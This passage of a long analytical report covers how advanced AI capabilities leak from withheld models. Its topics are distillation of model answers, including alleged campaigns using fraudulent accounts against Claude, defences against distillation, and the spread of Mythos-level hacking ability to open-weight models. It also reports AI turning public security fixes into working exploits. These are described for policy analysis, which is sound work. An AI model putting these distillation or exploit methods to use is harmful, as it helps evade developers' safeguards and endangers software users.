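Mathematicians are pressing for more openness, as biologists did over AlphaFold 3. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), an advisory group that had received over 600 replies to a survey asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The group pointed out that mathematicians who prove something important normally give talks and answer questions about it. OpenAI consulted the group and drew on its advice before the October release. An operator that publishes science will probably keep getting such requests, and rivals may learn a little from each answer that they didn't learn from the result.

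Formal proofs can also become training data if there are enough of them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude translated the proof of that theorem into Lean in 11 days, proving 30,300 smaller theorems on the way. Anthropic put the finished version online. A developer can use all of these examples to train an AI to write Lean proofs, and doesn't have to trust Anthropic because Lean's checker confirms each one. The examples would help much less in training an AI to do anything other than prove theorems.

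### Results about computing

Scientific results about computing itself seem the most likely to make AI cheaper, but many have no practical use. Aaronson's list of OpenAI's results includes a method for multiplying $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^{9/4}$ steps, where the previous record was about $n^{2.37}$. Theoretical methods like this usually have so much overhead that they save time only on matrices far larger than AI developers use.

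Another result on the list broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. It reduced the time needed to multiply two $n$-digit numbers from about $n \log n$ to roughly

$$n\,(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}.$$

For numbers with a trillion digits, this saves less than a trillionth of the work, even if the new method has no extra overhead.

Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model rewrote the code of more than 30 open biology models in just under four weeks, making them about four times faster on average. Anthropic published all the new code. In an earlier project, Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each protein it tried to design a binder for. If running the biology models accounted for all of that cost, the same work would now cost about $2,500, and more laboratories could afford it.

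This is the access effect, but for protein design rather than for building general AI. The rewritten code makes existing models cheaper to run. If the same internal model sped up language model training by as much, the result would directly lower the barrier to building language models, and Anthropic would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

Scientific outputs can be ranked roughly by how much they help someone build or run an AI of the same kind, starting with the least helpful:

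| Output | Example | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| A single result about nature or mathematics | The invariant subspace counterexample | Knowledge that an AI can find it |
| Facts about how the AI worked | OpenAI's figures on cost and prompts | Hints about where to put its effort |
| Thousands of results of the same type | AlphaFold 2's structures, Lean proofs | Training data for the same task |
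| Much faster software | The rewritten biology models | Lower costs from the day of release |
| A detailed description of the AI | The AlphaFold 3 supplement | Most of the design of a similar AI |

The order of the last two rows depends on the group, because faster software helps more than a description only if the group already has a good model. The theoretical results on Aaronson's list belong near the top of the table, even though they are about computing.

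An operator could therefore publish a cure or a proof at little risk, but it should be more careful with large collections of results. Protein structures mostly help people build AIs for biology. A general-purpose AI's written answers cover almost every subject, so a large collection of them could help train another general-purpose AI.

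## Model answers used to train other models

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. AI developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a model if they can get enough of its answers, even without its weights or any knowledge of its design.

### From questions to a trained student

Distillation has three steps:

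1. The developer collects questions, such as exam problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, and the developer records the answers, often throwing out the bad ones.
3. The student trains on the pairs of questions and answers.

During training, the student sees a question $x$ and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If $y_t$ is token number $t$ in the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

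$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token adds 2.3 to this total if the student gave it a 10% chance, but only 0.7 if the student gave it 50%. The total therefore falls as the student gets better at predicting what the teacher would write.

The student must already be a capable base model, which has learned language and many facts from an enormous amount of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1, the model that matched OpenAI's o1. R1's base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The answers DeepSeek later used for distillation came to about 4.3 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth as much. Distillation can therefore replace a late stage of training, but the developer still has to train a base model, which takes a lot of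 computing power, or download an open-weight one.

### Copying style and copying ability

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT looked better than they were. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Paid raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than their base models. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters had missed the errors.

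Switching to a larger base model helped much more than training on more answers. Narrow copying also worked, as about 6,000 examples of one type of factual question brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that type.

Two projects got much better results in January 2025. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct attempts, which gave it about 600,000 samples of reasoning. It added about 200,000 samples on writing, translation and other tasks, then trained smaller models on the combined set.

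In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far less data. They had a Google Gemini model answer 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and selected 1,000 that were difficult and varied. Training an open-weight 32-billion-parameter model on these questions and answers took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The table compares the resulting model with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions.

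| Model | Distillation samples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1's starting model | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 itself | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

s1 went from 8 correct answers to 17 on AIME, which has only 30 problems. Training accounted for seven of the nine extra answers, and the other two came from making the model keep thinking when it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples added little, but training on 1,000 badly chosen ones gave AIME scores about 30 points lower on average. Someone who can choose the questions well therefore needs far fewer answers to train on.

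These results contradict the 2023 study less than they seem to. The 2025 student models started from much better base models, and they trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusions. Most of the tests were in mathematics, and copying a teacher on narrow tasks had already worked in 2023. A thousand worked problems can probably teach a model to use mathematics from its earlier training, though they can't teach it facts missing from that training.

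### Answers with and without the reasoning

Models like R1 write out their reasoning before they give a final answer, and this reasoning seems to be the most valuable part for a student model. The s1 researchers graded only 53.6% of the answers in their set of 1,000 as correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. An operator who checks every answer for accuracy before releasing it may therefore do very little to make it less useful for distillation.

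Google, OpenAI and Anthropic limit how much of their models' reasoning customers can see, for example by showing only a summary. Experiments suggest that this makes it harder to train other models on the answers but is far from a complete defence. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model trained to carry out tasks on websites succeeded 41.5% of the time when its training included the teacher model's full reasoning and 33.6% of the time when it didn't. The student did worse with reasoning that was cut off partway than with none. It did worst, at 24.4%, when the teacher had a larger thinking budget, apparently because the teacher then put less of its thinking into the visible text.

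Outsiders can also fill in some of the reasoning that a model's answers leave out. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used a closed OpenAI model that shows its answers but not its reasoning. A student model trained on those answers plus reasoning from another model outscored one trained on the answers alone by 8.93 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 6.40 points on MATH-500.

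Final answers can also help train a model without the reasoning behind them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each result with the known answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, entirely in this way, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A large set of hard problems with reliable answers would therefore help a rival train its own model.

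### Anthropic's allegations of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid this, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China.

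MiniMax allegedly accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million, on similar subjects as well as data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had about 150,000, some of which were requests for Claude to grade answers. Such grades can serve as scores for reinforcement learning when no program can check the result.

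Anthropic said it traced each campaign to a particular company with "high confidence", but it published only a summary of its evidence. None of the three companies had responded publicly or to journalists when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' answers, and Google reported attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini.

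If Anthropic is right, answers leak much faster than information did at the firms Mansfield studied, where leaks typically took a year or so. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax could start using the new answers by the next day, though it still had to turn them into a better model.

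### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone" and calls for US sanctions. It also admits that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated the scale of the alleged distillation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he arrived at 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot. He called DeepSeek's share negligible. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training. He thought the alleged amount could meaningfully improve a model, but he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities.

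The same answers help a student model much less if it can already nearly match the teacher. s1 improved so much with 1,000 examples, but it started from a model with little training in long reasoning. DeepSeek already had R1, so its 150,000 exchanges would help it less, even though by Lambert's assumption they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not much less than the collection it used to distil R1.

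Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, makes a stronger version of this argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He argues that distillation mostly gives a model its first examples in a new area, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. R1-Zero's result supports this, since it came within two points of R1's AIME score with no examples of reasoning from another model. Beren also points out that American developers pay human experts to write similar examples, and that Chinese companies could do the same at greater cost.

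R1-Zero wasn't completely independent of other models, though. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say DeepSeek did not include these answers deliberately. The model may still have learned from them, and it would be hard to measure how much.

Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, written after a visit to most of the leading Chinese developers, attributes distillation to a shortage of data. The three accused companies are independent, so they lack the parent-company data available to a developer inside a large company such as ByteDance. The article predicts that losing access to American models would temporarily set back some Chinese companies. Lambert adds that distillation lets a company get around a shortage of chips by paying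 for the results of someone else's computing. To that extent, developers can use model answers to get around the chokepoint that has held back China's chipmakers.

The argument resumed in July 2026 over Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. A Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that Fable was released on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have trained a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quoted the reply and described other experts' complaints that the officials had offered no evidence.

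The dates make it very unlikely that Fable contributed much. A short final round of training could fit into two weeks, as s1 shows. But Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes distillation as the start of a long process that continues with more data and a lot of reinforcement learning. Lambert concluded that Fable probably had no impact on K3. The dates don't rule out a contribution from earlier Claude models, which Moonshot had allegedly been querying before February.

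China's government and state media rejected the accusation. A Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said it lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In a state science newspaper, 胡 (2026) credited K3's success to its design, which reportedly made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor (*正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行*). That may well be true, but a company can use both a better design and distillation in the same model.

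The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a more indirect argument for distillation. K3 did much worse on hacking than its general test scores would suggest. Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking questions, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have had few such answers to learn from. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot put less effort into hacking. Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies some time and money, but the public evidence doesn't show that they depended on it.

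### How much text a contained AI would release

A system that answers the public's questions is not contained, but it is a useful comparison. Suppose that 10 million people each get five 500-token answers a day. At the other extreme, a contained AI releases ten checked designs a year, each with 50,000 tokens of code and documentation. An operator might also let 100 approved specialists ask 20 questions each working day and get 1,000-token answers. All of these figures are invented.

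| What gets out | Tokens per year | Compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ten designs | 500,000 | 1/8,600 |
| Answers to 100 specialists | 500 million | About 1/9 |
| Answers to 10 million people | 9 trillion | About 2,100 times |

The public service releases 18 million times as much text as the contained AI. No one training a student model could collect all of it, but the exchanges that Anthropic complained about would amount to only about 2% to 4% of the service's answers in a year. The contained AI would need a century to release even 1,000 designs, the number of examples in s1.

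A chip's layout file could be far larger than 50,000 tokens, but most of it would be shapes, from which a model would learn little except layout. Outsiders also can't choose the questions the contained AI answers. In s1, the choice of questions made a difference of about 30 points, and MiniMax allegedly aimed its questions at the skills it wanted. Ten designs that the operator picked for its own reasons would be a very poor training set.

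Model answers could matter more in a field where no other AI has had any success. Beren notes that reinforcement learning needs some initial success to build on, and Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a model moves into a new area. A few hundred full solutions, with reasoning, to problems that no outside model can solve might be enough to get a rival started. The operator should therefore worry more about releasing many worked examples of the same new skill than about the total number of tokens.

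### What the safeguards cost

Leaving out the reasoning matters little for a finished chip design, because a buyer mainly wants to know whether the chip works. It matters more in science or medicine, where people want to check how the AI reached a conclusion. The operator's own staff could still read the reasoning inside the container, but outside experts would have to trust them. The student may also keep most of its ability, as the web experiment showed.

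Another approach is to alter the answers so that a student model learns less from them. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this. Without any defence, the teacher model solved 87% of the GSM8K problems and its student about 57%. The better-known defence seemed to cut the student's score to 34%, but the score recovered to 52% when the student gave more weight to the most useful examples. The teacher's accuracy fell to 82%, so honest users would lose about as many percentage points of accuracy as the student did. The teacher also took almost three times as long to answer. With the other defence, it took 1.6 times as long as it did undefended, and the accuracy results were much the same.

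*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that lets the teacher model reason normally, then rewrites its reasoning before release. Even fairly capable student models learned less from the rewritten version. Allouah and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting can make the reasoning considerably worse to read, which defeats much of the purpose of showing it.

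Narrow answer formats more reliably limit what a student model can learn. If the AI may only answer yes or no, a million answers contain at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than the text of a short novel. However, this also means nobody can ask the AI for a design or an explanation. Narrow answers can still be valuable to outsiders who control the questions. For example, a rival could submit its own model's attempts for grading and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The format is much safer when the operator also decides what to ask.

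Restricting access to a few users reduces the volume of answers and makes unusual behaviour easier to spot, but it turns away everyone else. It also still depends on trusting those few users. Each specialist in the example would receive 5,000 answers a year, so one dishonest specialist could copy five times as many examples as s1 used. Honest users can also leak answers unintentionally. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues got much of their training data from a website where people had shared about 90,000 of their conversations with ChatGPT.

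## Claude Mythos Preview: a withheld model and its rivals

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, to a small group of approved users because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was looser than containment, because the approved users could query the model themselves. But everyone else got only its results, mostly as repaired software. Despite the restriction, other developers soon had similar models.

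### From Mythos Preview to GPT-5.5

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it was giving Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations to find and repair flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* lists eleven companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that joined a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months.

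That forecast was doubtful from the start, because the same article reports, from an unnamed source, that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. On 30 April the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found that GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's hardest short security tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model scored 52.4%. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. The network had no defenders, so it is unclear what either model could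 do to a well-protected company.

Anthropic's model was still improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished the network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. If nine successes were spread at random among the 20 runs, the new checkpoint would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. A second simulation provides better evidence that Anthropic had moved ahead again, because the new checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 had failed it.

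The lead changed again within months. In July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the network attack, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

### When the open-weight models arrived

OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse a customer or block a dangerous request. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control, so an open-weight equivalent matters more for containment than GPT-5.5 does.

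Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July and published its weights soon afterwards. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, of how far a model can get in exploiting a known flaw, the leading models achieved the most serious outcome on about half of the 41 tasks, and K3 achieved it on none.

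A stronger open-weight model came a month later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) says that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

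| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| 23 July | AISI and CAISI publish their results for Kimi K3 | 107 |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | About 140 |
| 29 September | Anthropic describes GLM-5.3 as similarly capable | 175 |

Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, since it competes with Z.ai and had predicted that these abilities would spread. But if Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, anyone could download a model equivalent to Mythos Preview less than five months after the announcement, sooner than the earliest date in Graham's forecast.

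### Parallel invention or leakage

Sixteen days is far too short to train a frontier model, so OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview after the announcement. Distillation is also unlikely, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic could query the model before it was announced.

The simplest explanation is parallel invention. Anthropic and OpenAI use similar chips and much of the same public text, read the same research papers and hire from the same fairly small group of engineers. Both were also trying to build models that could write software and work alone for hours. AISI regards the hacking skill as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If so, OpenAI didn't need to learn any secret about cyberattacks. GCHQ kept its lead in public-key cryptography for years, but it had fewer competitors working on the same problem than Anthropic did.

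The closeness of the dates is less suspicious than it looks. Suppose $n$ developers would each reach a certain level on a random day within the same period of $W$ days, without learning anything from one another. The chance that the second gets there within $g$ days of the first is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{g}{W}\right)^n.$$

Over a six-month period, the chance of a gap of 16 days or less is about 17% with two developers and about 31% with four. These assumptions are invented, and release dates also depend on marketing and safety testing, but a near-tie between companies at a similar stage can be explained without a leak.

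A leak is still possible. A departing employee could take a training method to another company a year before either company uses it in a product. The press had also described Mythos before Anthropic announced it. Shared inputs and leaks overlap, because some of what the companies all know came from earlier leaks.

An investigator with access to both companies' records could resolve much of the uncertainty about whether OpenAI developed its methods independently. Dated experiments would show whether OpenAI was using the crucial methods before anyone there could have heard of Anthropic's. An arbitrary setting or odd failure that appeared in both models would suggest a leak much more strongly than similar scores do, because developers working separately can reach similar scores but are unlikely to share the same quirk. The investigator could also check whether developers who had hired Anthropic's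 staff caught up sooner than those who hadn't. The companies have published no such evidence, so parallel invention remains the best guess for GPT-5.5.

Later models are harder to explain. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all develop their own AI models, were partners in Glasswing. Their staff could study what Mythos Preview did well and how it approached problems. Anthropic had good reason to include these companies, because billions of people use their software, but it was showing a withheld model to some of the organisations best able to learn from it.

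### Whether the announcement spurred rivals

Anthropic also disclosed that such a model was possible and roughly how good it was. OpenAI had no time to use this information in training GPT-5.5, but may have released the model sooner because of it.

Z.ai had longer, publishing GLM-5.3's weights about 20 weeks after the announcement. Axios reports that the company trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes this as new post-training, the stage in which developers refine a base model. Twenty weeks is enough time to change the plan for that stage. A company with limited computing power might well have chosen to use it for training in hacking after seeing the attention Mythos Preview received.

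But Z.ai already seems to have been good at building models with cyber skills. CAISI found that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, resembled an American model from December 2025 in general ability but one from February 2026 in cyber skills. Some of the work behind that result probably began before April. Z.ai also called GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities "emergent", which suggests that part of the improvement came from training the model to program. The Mythos announcement may have brought GLM-5.3 forward by a few weeks or months, but it probably wasn't the reason Z.ai could build it.

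### How far behind open-weight models usually are

Mythos Preview is only one case. Measurements of the general gap between open-weight and closed models cover many more, and they mostly work in the same way. The analyst takes the best open-weight score on a given day and looks up when a closed model first reached it. If $s(t)$ is the best open-weight score on date $t$, and $T(s)$ is the first date on which a closed model scored at least $s$, the lag is

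$$L(t) = t - T(s(t)).$$

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months on an index that combines many tests. Its update put the average at four months by May 2026. For cyber skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months in *The state of open source AI* (2026).

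The newest figure is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

A few months can be a substantial difference in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model that is $L$ months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

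$$2^{L/4.7},$$

which is 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for a lag of seven.

### Why the measurements disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows how widely estimates can differ for a single model:

| Source | What it measured | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | A public index of general ability | 2.2 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
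| CAISI | General ability, on its own set of tests | About 8 months |

The first row is from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks more than 300 open models, and the last is from CAISI (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on AISI's simulated network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led in cyber skills.

Part of the difference is probably due to practice, since developers can train on problems that resemble a public test, or even accidentally on the test itself. In mid-2026, open models were about eight to ten months behind on benchmarks that keep their questions private, compared with four to six months on public ones. The true gap on private tests may be somewhat smaller, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. The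 gap could be larger for ordinary work, because real tasks resemble public benchmarks even less than private tests do.

The lag also depends on the type of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and seven on the long network attack. A model that can do each step of a long task can still fail to complete the whole sequence.

The measured lag also depends on the date the analyst counts back from. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither it nor the model it had matched had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. An average over a whole year will therefore be longer than an average over release days alone.

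This also affects the verdict on GLM-5.3. In mid-October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared it with earlier closed models. Counting back six to seven months from that comparison gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, when the best public models were clearly weaker. Barry's figure therefore supports Anthropic's claim only if the gap is counted from the date of the comparison.

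Raschka's biggest omission, for a question about containment, is the withheld models. He counts only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally before April. The lag must be longer, perhaps by several months, when measured from the date a company obtains a result rather than the date it sells it.

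Extending any trend in these figures is also risky. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on a popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe this, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure was 93 days. Cyber skills seem to have spread faster over the past year, but on the private and public benchmarks together, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown by mid-2026.

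### What it took to replicate GPT-3

Rivals used to take much longer to catch up. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 without releasing its weights. By early 2022, EleutherAI, a research group whose founders wanted to replicate GPT-3, had built a model only about a ninth of its size. A Chinese attempt, PanGu-α, also fell short. In May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper, Meta gave researchers access to OPT-175B, which it called comparable to GPT-3.

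DeepMind was quicker. By the end of 2020 it had trained Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, but it didn't announce the model until December 2021. Public announcements therefore made DeepMind look about 18 months behind OpenAI, when it was really about seven months behind.

The delay for open models has therefore shrunk from two years to between two and ten months. Leaks may have become faster, but followers are also better equipped. Training GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ computing operations, which few organisations could afford in 2020 and fewer still thought worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 18 times as many to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model it released in January 2026. Companies like Moonshot now have large clusters, experienced staff and previous models to build on. These give them the absorptive capacity that Cohen and Levinthal described, which shortens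 the delay whether a follower uses a leaked idea or rediscovers it.

A new model also spreads less widely at first than "anyone can download it" suggests. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. A hobbyist who wants to run a model at home therefore waits longer than a company with its own servers.

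The cost falls along with the wait for those who can run or rent the larger models. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also less capable, so these are not prices for the same result. But on the short tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 a task and Opus cost $12.50.

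### What a security fix gives away

Anthropic's partners used their head start with Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Somebody then has to repair each flaw, and the repairs are the main way the model's work reaches the public.

A repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Open-source projects usually publish the corrected code before the update reaches users' computers. Anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out what was wrong, while users still have the flaw until the update arrives.

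In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry tested how much this would help an attacker in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They used GLM-5.3 and security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. Without human help, the model turned the fixes into attacks on six recent Firefox releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each.

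GLM-5.3 didn't have to discover the flaws, because the fixes pointed to them. The experiment doesn't depend on who found the flaws first, so the same could happen with a flaw that only a withheld model could find. An outsider with a weaker model would then get the benefit of the stronger model for that flaw, even though the stronger model's weights and answers had never left the company.

The information loses most of its value once people install the update. Software makers could protect users by shipping each update on the day they publish the code, or by keeping the code private until the update ships, though open-source projects would have to give up some openness. There is little sign of damage so far. Blanco reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. That is only mildly reassuring, since a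 victim often can't tell which model an attacker used.

Thousands of fixes could also become training data, as AlphaFold 2's predicted structures did, if a developer paired each fix with the flawed code it replaced. Training on these pairs would make the developer's model better at finding flaws, without the developer ever having access to Mythos Preview.

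## A worked estimate for a contained AI

The leak lags in these cases run from about a day for a chatbot's answers to decades for the ability to manufacture advanced chips. How much a lag matters depends on how fast the barrier is falling for other reasons. Combining the two in a short calculation gives an estimate of when a follower could afford to train an AI that only a leader can afford today.

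### The formula

Suppose training an AI with some dangerous capability costs $C_0$ today, and a follower can spend $B$. Each year, better hardware and ordinary algorithmic progress (the progress people would make without the contained AI) divide the cost by some factor. It is easier to work with the logarithms of these factors, because logarithms add where factors multiply. Let $h$ be the yearly log rate for hardware, $a$ the rate for ordinary algorithms and $x$ the extra algorithmic progress from the contained AI. A share $s$ of that extra progress leaks, after a lag of $L$ years. Once $t$ is greater than $L$, the follower's cost is given by

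$$\ln C(t) = \ln C_0 - (h + a)\,t - s\,x\,(t - L).$$

The follower can afford the AI when $C(t) = B$. Solving for that time gives

$$T = \frac{\ln(C_0/B) + s\,x\,L}{h + a + s\,x},$$

which is valid only if $T$ is greater than $L$. Otherwise the follower gets there before any leaked method arrives, and $T$ is simply $\ln(C_0/B)/(h+a)$.

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion and a follower has $10 million. Hardware gets 1.4 times better per dollar each year, ordinary algorithms get 3 times better, and the contained AI adds a further factor of 3. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not forecasts.

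| Share that leaks | Leak lag | Years until the follower can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 year | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 2.6 |
| All of it | 3 months | 1.9 |

Even the worst leak brings the date forward by only about 16 months. Without any leak, hardware and ordinary algorithms together cut the AI's cost by a factor of 4.2 every year, or a factor of 100 in 3.2 years. A perfect container leaves both rates unchanged, because chipmakers keep improving their products and other developers keep doing research. Only something like the worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues propose would bring $h$ and $a$ close to zero.

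$T$ is the date when the follower can pay for the computing. The follower still needs skilled staff and some months to train the AI, so it would have the AI later than $T$.

### The newest published rates

Several estimates support a threefold yearly improvement in ordinary algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months, although one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the price of running open models rather than the cost of training them.

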